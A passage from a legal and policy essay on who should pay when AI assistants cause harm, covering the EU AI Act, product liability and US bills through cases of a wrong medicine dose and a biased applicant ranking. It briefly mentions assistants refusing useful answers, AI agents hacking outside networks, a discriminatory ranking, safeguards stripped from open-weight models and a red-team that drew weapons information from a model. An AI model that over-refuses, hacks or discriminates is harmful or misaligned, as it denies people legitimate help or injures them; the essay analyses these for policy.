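If the assistant isn't a device, those duties don't apply. Irene can still complain to the authority that supervises it if she has grounds to think the developer broke another of the Act's rules. Article 82, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, also lets authorities order changes to a dangerous system that complies with the Act, but only if the system is high-risk. Other product safety laws may give them more power. None of these steps would compensate Irene for her injury.

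### How a broken safety rule helps prove a defect

The AI Act can still affect compensation indirectly. Under the product liability directive, a court presumes a defect if the product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.

If the assistant is an unapproved medical device, Irene has a good argument, because independent assessment is meant to find dangerous faults before patients rely on a device. From August 2028, she could also point to a failure to test the assistant for dosing errors. A missing entry in a public register would help her little, since registration doesn't prevent overdoses. The duty to document a general-purpose model would also be hard to use, because the documentation is mainly meant for authorities and other companies, and the developer could argue that the duty is not a product safety requirement.

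Under Article 7, a court assessing a defect must consider any recall or other safety intervention, so a successful complaint to an authority could strengthen Irene's claim.

Complying with legal requirements protects a developer much less than breaching them harms it. The directive excuses a manufacturer only if the defect is *due to* compliance, meaning that the law effectively required the dangerous design. A developer that passed every required test could still be liable for Irene's schedule.

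American law has a similar imbalance. Under the 1998 Restatement, a product that breaks an applicable safety rule is defective with respect to the risk that the rule addresses, while compliance is only evidence that the product was safe. But the rule must apply to the product in America, and the AI Act normally does not.

Someone whose loss falls outside the directive might still use a breach of the AI Act to support a negligence claim. The European Law Institute mentions this possibility, but such claims depend on national law. The Institute had proposed a common European scheme of liability for breaking product safety law, but EU legislators didn't adopt the scheme.

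### Case two: a rejected applicant

In March 2028 a haulage company in Munich with 40 employees wants to hire a route planner. A manager pastes 60 CVs into the assistant, asks it to rank them and interviews the top five candidates. Clara, who is better qualified than two of the five, comes 38th. The assistant marked her down for two gaps in her CV, both for maternity leave, and the manager didn't notice.

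The AI Act's high-risk rules for hiring apply from 2 December 2027. If the company had rejected Clara a month before that date, it would have owed her none of the duties described below.

The developer's terms allow people to use the assistant for hiring if a person reviews the result, and its marketing promises help with any office task. Under the European Commission's draft, these statements make ranking applicants part of the assistant's intended purpose, so the developer is the provider of a high-risk system and the haulage company is a deployer. This result suits the case better than DLA Piper's (2026) view that the user sets the purpose, because the developer permitted the ranking and is the only company that could have tested the model properly.

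The developer should have examined its data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and taken measures to correct them. The haulage company should have given a competent person real authority over the ranking, told Clara that it was using AI, and kept any system logs it controlled for at least six months. It did not have to assess the effects on fundamental rights in advance, because the Act requires that mainly of public bodies, companies that provide public services, and those that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance.

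Article 86 is the most useful provision for Clara because it lets her demand a clear explanation from the haulage company of the assistant's role and the main elements of the company's decision. Rejected applicants have often struggled to get such information. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that an applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, although a refusal to disclose anything could count as evidence of discrimination. If the explanation mentioned the gaps in Clara's CV, she would have a strong claim under national discrimination law, and any compensation would come under that law. But she may never use her right to an explanation if the company doesn't tell her about the AI ranking.

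The Act also counts a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights as a serious incident, which could cover discrimination like this. A company that identifies such an incident must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. The haulage company would in effect have to report its own unlawful decision, which gives it a reason not to examine its rankings closely.

A deployer that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The haulage company has a turnover of €8 million, so it would pay at most €240,000, none of which would go to Clara.

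Product liability offers her very little, because discrimination alone doesn't trigger the directive. If the rejection led to depression and a doctor certified it, she could claim for therapy and for wages lost to the illness, but not for the salary of the job she didn't get. She would also have to prove that the assistant was unsafe, although her complaint is that it treated her unfairly. Product liability would be no more useful in the United States, where she would also have to rely mainly on discrimination law.

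### What neither law reaches

Neither product liability nor the AI Act would compensate Clara for her lost salary. The European Law Institute points out that the directive also often doesn't cover harm from manipulation or from the exploitation of vulnerable people. The AI Act bans some harmful manipulation but gives victims no right to compensation. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, does have an article on compensation.

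Product liability also doesn't cover near misses. If Irene had checked the label on the first morning, she would not have been injured and would have had no claim. Unless she or the developer reported the error, the assistant could have given the next patient the same schedule.

People also can't claim compensation under either law for an unnecessary refusal, such as when an assistant won't say whether to take a tablet with food. The American risk-utility test counts that loss, but only in the developer's favor. A cautious developer therefore has a legal reason to make its assistant refuse too much, and its main reason not to is that customers may leave.

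| | American product liability | EU product liability directive | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A defect causes harm | A defect causes harm, and the product reached the EU market after 8 December 2026 | For high-risk duties, a listed use or a regulated product such as a medical device; nobody has to be hurt |
| **Weight of the developer's statement** | Terms don't bar injury claims; warnings and advertising affect defect and blame | Terms can't limit liability; presentation is one factor among several | Often decides whether a system is high-risk and who its provider is |
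| **Harm covered** | Mainly injury and property damage | Injury, including certified psychological illness, and damage to private property or data | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including discrimination |
| **Who can act** | The injured person or their family | The injured person, their heirs or an insurer that takes over the claim | Authorities; individuals can complain and sometimes demand an explanation |
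| **Remedy** | Compensation, sometimes with punitive damages | Compensation only | Corrections, recalls and fines |
| **Irene** | Good claim, less her share of the blame | Stronger claim, with a possible reduction for her own fault | Depends on medical-device law; no payment |
| **Clara** | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | An explanation she can use in a discrimination claim |

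## What developers should be obliged to do

The developer of Irene's assistant knew from its logs that people asked about doses, and its advertisement encouraged them to. Yet unless the assistant was a medical device, no law clearly required the developer to test its dosing advice before she followed it. Legislators, campaigners and legal scholars have proposed duties that would fill this gap. These range from only requiring a developer's statements to be consistent with each other to making it pay for harm regardless of what its contracts say.

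### Consistent statements

A law could require a developer to describe its product consistently in its contract, documentation and advertising. In practice, someone at the company would need the authority to stop an advertisement that promotes a use the terms prohibit. Irene's developer would have had to cut the last scene of its advertisement or withdraw its ban on medical reliance, and neither would have been much of a burden.

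The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill by the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, would enforce part of this duty. It would make a developer liable if a product does not meet an "express warranty" and someone is harmed as a result. Such a warranty includes any "material, positive statement, affirmation of fact, promise, or description", so a specific claim in an advertisement would count.

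A developer could meet a consistency duty by being equally vague everywhere. It could state in its advertising, contract and model card that its assistant "helps with anything lawful", which would be consistent but wouldn't tell a parent whether the assistant is intended for medical questions. The duty would still stop a developer from attracting customers with one description and defending itself in court with another.

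### Publishing foreseeable uses

Developers could also be required to publish the uses they expect, whether or not they intend them. Rane comes close to proposing this in *The Foreseeability Paradox*. Rane argues that ordinary people can't predict an AI system's mistakes, because they are unlike human mistakes and fluent language makes people assume human judgement. Developers could find these mistakes by testing, but they have little incentive to look for them or to share what they find.

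Rane would therefore require developers of closed models to investigate how their models behave and publish the results, including how they fail with average consumers. Independent testers would try each model on a representative sample of its actual uses, and a new use would need a review. Rane doesn't explicitly ask for a list of foreseeable uses, but testers would need one to choose a representative sample.

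The main closed-model developers publish system cards, and Anthropic has published several studies of how people use Claude, so Rane is too harsh in claiming that these developers reveal no such analyses. But a parent can't learn from these publications how often an assistant gets a child's dose wrong. A useful entry might read: "Many people ask about children's doses. We did not design the assistant for this. In tests it sometimes confused milligrams with millilitres."

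Colorado nearly required such entries, then backed away. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required developers of high-risk systems to give their business customers a general statement of the "reasonably foreseeable uses" and known harmful uses. The bill as enacted still did not make developers responsible for every use they had to list, because their duty to take reasonable care against discrimination covered only "intended and contracted uses".

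Colorado's 2024 law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it. It covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and healthcare. Baker Botts' *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act* shows that developers must now describe a tool's "intended uses" and known harmful or inappropriate uses, so they no longer have to describe other foreseeable uses.

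Under the new law, a developer also isn't liable if a customer uses the tool in a way the developer did not intend, advertise or contract for, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation*. Chatbots fall outside the law if nobody advertises, configures or intends them for such decisions and a usage policy forbids that use. The law firm ZwillGen expects most general-purpose chatbots to be exempt. But a policy like Anthropic's, which allows AI to rank job applicants as long as a person reviews the result, may not count as forbidding that use.

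Colorado has therefore made a written ban more valuable to developers, whether or not customers obey it. The EU's Council at least attached a good-faith condition to a similar exemption in 2022. Business groups still consider the Colorado rules too burdensome. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) says in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the state has not estimated the cost of compliance and that companies need at least twelve months after the final rules. The request for an estimate is reasonable because small developers can't plan for the cost without one.

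A list of a general-purpose model's foreseeable uses doesn't need to be complete, and couldn't be. A developer could report the most common categories of use in its logs and any rarer ones where a mistake could seriously injure someone. Companies worry that an injured person's lawyer would treat the list as an admission of fault. Rane suggests that regulators might offer legal protection, in some cases, to developers that are unusually open with safety information. That protection should cover publishing the information but not the defect itself, because otherwise a developer could avoid paying damages for a dangerous error by disclosing it.

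### Assessing misuse before release

Medical device manufacturers already have a method for dealing with misuse, set out in ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. They document the intended use and the reasonably foreseeable misuse, identify the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they must first try to remove the danger through design, then turn to protective measures, and use warnings only for the risk that remains.

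For a question about fever medicine, the assessment would start with a plausible scenario in which a parent asks late at night without mentioning the child's weight, the assistant bases the dose on an average child's weight, and the parent measures out too much. The developer could then have several hundred parents try such questions on the assistant and count the unsafe doses. If there were too many, the standard would require the developer to change how the assistant handles the question before adding a warning.

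The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures that the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in July 2026, would make such work relevant in court. Judges deciding whether an AI model was defective would consider how the developer had assessed foreseeable misuse, and whether it had tested the model in any high-risk field where people would foreseeably use it and retested it after a significant change.

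*It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for mandatory tests of chatbots' safety for children, with the results made public. It cites an October review in which Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media for families, found that ChatGPT for Teens did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. If outsiders can find such a failure by testing the finished product, its developer could have found it before release.

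Trials with real people are expensive. The medical study by Bean and colleagues needed 1,298 participants, and simulated patients were a poor substitute. Developers also release new models every few months. A large company could afford a few such trials for its most dangerous common uses, but a start-up probably couldn't. Regulators could let small firms rely on shared tests of the underlying model and pay only to test their own changes.

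A more basic difficulty is that ISO 14971 was written for devices with a stated purpose and leaves manufacturers to set their own limits for acceptable risk. A developer of a general-purpose model would have to choose which misuses to study and how many injuries to accept. An outside reviewer should therefore see both choices, or the assessment could become a long justification of whatever the company had already decided to release.

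### Monitoring use and acting on it

No developer will think of every use before release, so it also needs to look at how people use the model afterwards. The Future of Life Institute would have courts consider whether a developer monitored its model, gave people a way to report harm, and investigated and corrected problems in time. The EU's ban on systems that produce intimate images already includes a duty to correct known misuse.

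A developer can do this without reading everyone's conversations. Suppose its software counts two million conversations a year about doses, and pharmacists read a random 1,000 of them, or one in 2,000, with names and other personal details removed. If five contain a dangerous error, the best estimate is 10,000 dangerous errors a year. With so few errors in the sample, the true number could plausibly be from about 3,000 to 23,000, but even the lowest figure would justify a correction.

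Privacy is still a serious objection. People tell assistants about illnesses, marriages and crimes, and removing a name doesn't always hide who wrote a message. The Future of Life Institute's bill would make developers keep safety records, including logs of the model's behaviour, for at least six years. A large store of intimate conversations would attract hackers and lawyers. Legislators could reduce the danger by requiring developers to keep counts, test results and a small anonymised sample, and to delete the rest on a normal schedule. Monitoring for faulty answers also doesn't require developers to report users to the police. The lonely widower's conversations might help a developer learn about dependence without anyone at the company knowing who he is.

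A duty to monitor would partly address Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages companies from investigating their own risks. Under the model bill, if a developer couldn't produce the required records, the court could assume that the records would have counted against it. But the company would still decide how thoroughly to investigate. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts empowered to ensure that developers investigate properly, and considers such regulation urgent.

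The law must also specify what a developer has to do about its findings, and the response should depend on the danger. If the developer finds in its logs that many people ask for poems about their dogs, it need not act. If it finds thousands of recruiters ranking applicants in breach of the usage policy, it could tell them about the rule, block the most obvious requests or offer a properly tested hiring product. If it finds dangerous dosing errors in the model's answers, it should fix the answers or stop giving them until it can.

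Monitoring doesn't work for a model that people run on their own computers. Its developer can still collect reports, search public forums for failures and correct the next version. Because the developer will learn less after release, it should test more beforehand.

### Safeguards and their limits

Developers should have to build safeguards where people will foreseeably rely on an answer, a wrong answer could seriously hurt them, and a workable safeguard exists. The Future of Life Institute's bill would have courts consider whether a model's safeguards were "reasonably robust" against foreseeable attempts to get around them. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a federal duty of care requiring chatbot companies to take precautions against foreseeable harm to minors.

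Developers can't simply delete a dangerous use from a model. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after leaving cyberattack material out of its training to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, this lowered its score on a hacking test only from 90.5% to 81%. The share of tasks the model failed doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but it lost only about a sixth of its improvement over the previous model, which had scored 33%.

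This is probably because breaking into software takes much the same skills as writing and repairing it, and Moonshot wanted a model that was good at programming. Similarly, a model that can read a medical article and do arithmetic can calculate a dose, even if its developer removes every dosing table from the training material. Without the tables, it might calculate the dose less accurately, which would be worse for the parent who asks anyway.

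The result shows that missing training material isn't enough for a developer to declare that a use is no longer possible. It doesn't show that safeguards are pointless, since a developer that runs the model on its own servers can also train it to refuse, filter its answers, limit who may use it and close accounts. But Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, so anyone with enough computing power can now run it without the company's filters.

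Too many safeguards would make assistants refuse to give useful answers, and liability law already encourages developers to err in that direction. A regulator could partly correct this by requiring developers to measure wrongful refusals in the same trials that measure dangerous answers. It could then see when a safeguard is too blunt, for example if it prevents ten injuries by turning away a million people.

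Adults are also entitled to make decisions that others consider unwise. Side effects may give a patient good reason to stop a medicine, and an assistant that refuses to discuss stopping could leave the patient to do it without any information. The assistant should explain the danger, ask whether the prescribing doctor knows and help the patient prepare for that conversation. This argument is weaker when somebody else is in danger, like the feverish child, or when the person asking is too distressed to weigh the answer.

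It is also weaker for children. The GUARD Act, another of Hawley's bills, would ban AI companions for minors and make chatbots disclose that they are neither human nor professionals. According to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), a notice from the senator's office, the Senate Judiciary Committee passed the bill unanimously in April. The disclosure is harmless but, like other general warnings, probably won't change much. The ban would do more, but it would also remove companions from teenagers who use them without harm, and it would depend on age checks, which carry privacy risks.

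Free speech protections limit what American legislators can require. They could hardly tell developers which opinions a model may express, but a duty to ask for a patient's weight before calculating a dose doesn't favour any viewpoint. The AI LEAD Act states in its findings that it sets product rules "without implicating expressive speech". The Future of Life Institute's bill is more exposed to a challenge because it would treat every harmful output as a product, and a state can't remove constitutional protection from speech by calling it a product.

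### Liability that contracts can't remove

The heaviest duty would be to pay for the harm that remains. Three American proposals would impose some form of it.

| | Future of Life Institute's model bill | AI LEAD Act | AI Agent Accountability Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Which developers** | Those with highly capable general-purpose models | Those with almost any AI system | Those with AI agents |
| **Which harm** | Mainly what state product liability law covers | Injury, property damage, financial loss, damage to reputation and some emotional harm | Hacking |
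| **When the developer is liable** | The model was defective, judged partly by testing, monitoring and safeguards | It was careless, broke an express warranty or sold a product that was defective in foreseeable use or misuse | It lacked reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known that the agent could hack |
| **Stage reached** | A text for states to adopt | In a Senate committee | Introduced around 1 October 2026 |

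The AI LEAD Act would let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers in federal court. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car. Parents can already sue the maker of such a toy. Under the bill, terms of service could not waive anyone's rights or unreasonably limit liability. Because the bill covers financial loss, it could also help people who lost money on bad investment advice.

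The bill treats stated purposes sensibly in one respect, because a developer couldn't escape liability by declaring a predictable use unintended. It would be strictly liable for a defect that makes its product unreasonably dangerous when people use or misuse it "in a reasonably foreseeable manner". If the developer stated no intended use, a court would infer one from the product's target market and distribution. That inference would matter mainly for customers, who would be liable like a developer if they intentionally misused a product and caused harm.

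The Future of Life Institute would go further on contracts. Its bill would void any clause that makes a customer cover the developer's losses, as well as terms of service that waive or limit claims. The rule has a good purpose, because a developer can now pass much of its risk to a start-up that cannot inspect the model. Large companies with experienced lawyers need it less. Two such companies might sensibly agree that the one with better insurance will bear a loss, and the law could allow that as long as their agreement doesn't reduce what the injured person can recover.

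Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy designed the AI Agent Accountability Act after AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley wanted to make companies liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes stricter terms for developers, who could face civil and criminal liability if they should have known of the agent's hacking ability. A published score of 81% on a hacking test would show that the developer knew of it. The dispute would be over whether leaving out training material, together with any other measures, was a reasonable safeguard.

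The Hawley–Murphy bill would not help Irene or Clara, because neither was hacked. Another Senate draft from September would let the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) adds in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would override state AI laws. If Congress passed it with a narrow focus on catastrophes, people injured by everyday advice could lose state protections without gaining federal ones.

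Many Republicans, including President Trump, resist new rules because they fear falling behind China. The AI LEAD Act's sponsors respond in the Senate Judiciary Committee's one-page summary, *AI LEAD Act*, that their bill does not prescribe specific development steps. Companies could therefore choose the cheapest way to make a product safe, but a small firm would have to guess what a jury will later consider reasonable. The National Law Review also raises a fairness problem, because the bill would apply to harm that occurred before it became law. The Future of Life Institute's bill covers only harm that occurs after it becomes law, including harm from models already released.

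Both bills would also cover more developers than their supporters may want. The Future of Life Institute's bill mentions a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's, but a company below it would still be covered if it maintained a model with the listed capabilities. The AI LEAD Act has no size limit, and its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include a student's statistics program. An exemption for small, non-commercial projects, like the EU's for free software, would remove most of this problem. Small companies that sell medical advice should not be exempt, because a wrong dose from a start-up is as dangerous as one from OpenAI.

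Open-weight developers face a greater risk of liability. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, a developer remains responsible for changes that it knew or should have known the release would enable. People routinely strip safeguards from downloadable models, so developers would be responsible for most removals. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they improve transparency and strengthen defences. Open-weight models also let a hospital keep patients' questions on its own computers. But security researchers at the British firm Mindgard got Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 to produce dangerous information about terrorism and biological weapons.

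A developer's obligations should depend on how dangerous its model is. If someone retrains a small translation model to write scams, the original developer shouldn't be liable. But the developer of a model that can break into well-defended networks knows that publishing the weights can't be undone, so before publishing them it should have to show that the model would be acceptably safe without its filters.

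### Negligence or strict liability

Scholars disagree about whether a careful developer should pay for harm its model causes. At the September hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, Roll Call reports. Ramakrishnan cites other scholars who favour it, including Renee Henson, who would treat AI that causes catastrophic harm like other abnormally dangerous activities. The case for strict liability is that the developer knows the most about its model, profits from it and can spread the cost of injuries across all its customers.

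Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because of benefits that the developer doesn't collect, and Irene's case can illustrate why they matter. Suppose the developer adds the question about how often the doctor prescribed each medicine. Asking it costs $1.5 million a year, and injuries costing $3 million still occur.

| Developer's yearly cost | Negligence | Paying for every injury |
|---|---|---|
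| **Running the safeguard** | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| **Compensation** | $0 | $3 million |
| **Total** | $1.5 million | $4.5 million |

If conversations about doses bring in $3 million a year, the developer would keep answering under a negligence rule, but it would save money by refusing all such questions if it had to pay for every injury. Refusing would prevent $3 million of injuries, but patients would lose nearly two million useful answers, worth almost $20 million at $10 each.

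But under negligence, the people who are still injured receive nothing, although everyone else has benefited from the product that hurt them. If the developer could charge about $1.50 more for each conversation about doses, it could compensate all of them and still make a profit. Strict liability therefore works better for a paid medical product than for a free assistant, whose developer can more easily refuse to discuss doses than charge for doing so.

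The two sides are closer than their labels suggest. Both product liability bills would require proof of a defect, so a developer with a reasonably safe model would not automatically pay for every wrong answer. Ramakrishnan's proposed rule for clear malfunctions would make negligence easier to prove. The AI LEAD Act contains a similar rule, which would let a court infer a defect from the kind of accident that happened. Irene would probably win under either approach because the error in her schedule was clear-cut.

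Ramakrishnan would also extend negligence liability to some financial and emotional harm that it often doesn't cover now, when a model's behavior is closely comparable to serious human wrongdoing. A developer could then be liable if its chatbot defrauded an investor, though not if the chatbot gave an honest but poor tip. This is narrower than the AI LEAD Act's coverage of financial loss and easier to defend, since no developer could afford to insure every user's investments.

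Even good liability rules fail if the developer can't pay. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, as Americans for Responsible Innovation notes, while Disney was offering to license its technology. Legislators could make developers of widely used assistants carry insurance, as many countries do with drivers. The premiums would also give developers a reason to test, though insurers would at first have few past claims to base prices on.

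### Dividing responsibility

Duties should fall on whoever can foresee the harm and prevent it with reasonable effort. Often more than one party can, and each should then do its part.

| Situation | Model developer | Business offering or using the system | Person using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A parent asks a general assistant for a dose** | Tests common dosing questions and asks for missing facts | Usually the same company | Answers honestly and follows a specific warning |
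| **A patient uses a start-up's medication adviser** | Fixes or discloses known errors | Tests its own product and arranges professional review | Answers honestly and follows a specific warning |
| **A recruiter ranks applicants** | Tests for bias if it allows this, or enforces its ban | Reviews the ranking properly and tells applicants | The recruiter follows the firm's rules |
| **A fraudster writes scam messages** | Makes abuse harder and closes accounts | Reports abuse it discovers | Bears most of the blame |
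| **Someone strips the safeguards from an open-weight model** | Assesses this risk before release | Tests any altered version it offers | Answers for deliberate harm |

The developer should be responsible for errors in the model and for dangers that show up only in patterns across millions of conversations, because no business using the model can see those patterns. A business knows its own customers and what they will do with an answer. A hospital knows that its patients take several medicines at once, and a recruiter knows that shortlisting five of 40 applicants means rejecting 35. The user knows facts that nobody else can supply, such as a child's weight or a doctor's instructions.

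A contract should not give a duty to someone who can't carry it out. A small recruitment firm that promises to review a model's rankings still can't examine how the model learned to penalise maternity leave. The Future of Life Institute wants courts to divide the cost partly according to each defendant's access to information about the model's risks, which would usually place more of it on the developer. Colorado's new law divides fault between developers and their customers. The law firm Finnegan reports that the law also voids contract clauses that make someone else pay for a company's own part in unlawful discrimination.

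It is harder to settle how much an innocent business should pay when the developer cannot be made to pay. Under the AI LEAD Act, a court would normally dismiss the claim against a business that had neither modified nor misused the product. But if the developer were bankrupt or outside the court's jurisdiction, the business could have to pay in its place. A start-up that built its adviser on a foreign open-weight model could be ruined by an error it had no part in creating. The patient had even less to do with the error, though, and the start-up chose the developer. It could insure itself or choose a developer that could be made to pay.

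Users need clearer protection than either product liability bill gives them. Both bills define "deployer" broadly enough to include someone who uses an assistant at home. Read literally, the AI LEAD Act could treat a parent as the developer if they knowingly used an assistant against its stated purpose and their child was hurt. The drafters are very unlikely to have wanted that, and limiting "deployer" to professional use, as the EU's AI Act does, would prevent it.

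Rane would not hold ordinary people responsible for foreseeing how an AI system behaves. That is right for hidden errors, such as a plausible but wrong dose. As a general rule, it is too generous. A lawyer can look up a citation, and an adult who has just read that a schedule is unsafe with their medicine has been warned. Someone who lies to an assistant to get instructions for hurting another person should bear most of the blame, even if the developer should have made the lie less effective. A parent who gives their child's correct weight, receives a clear answer and sees no sign that anything is wrong should bear little or no blame.
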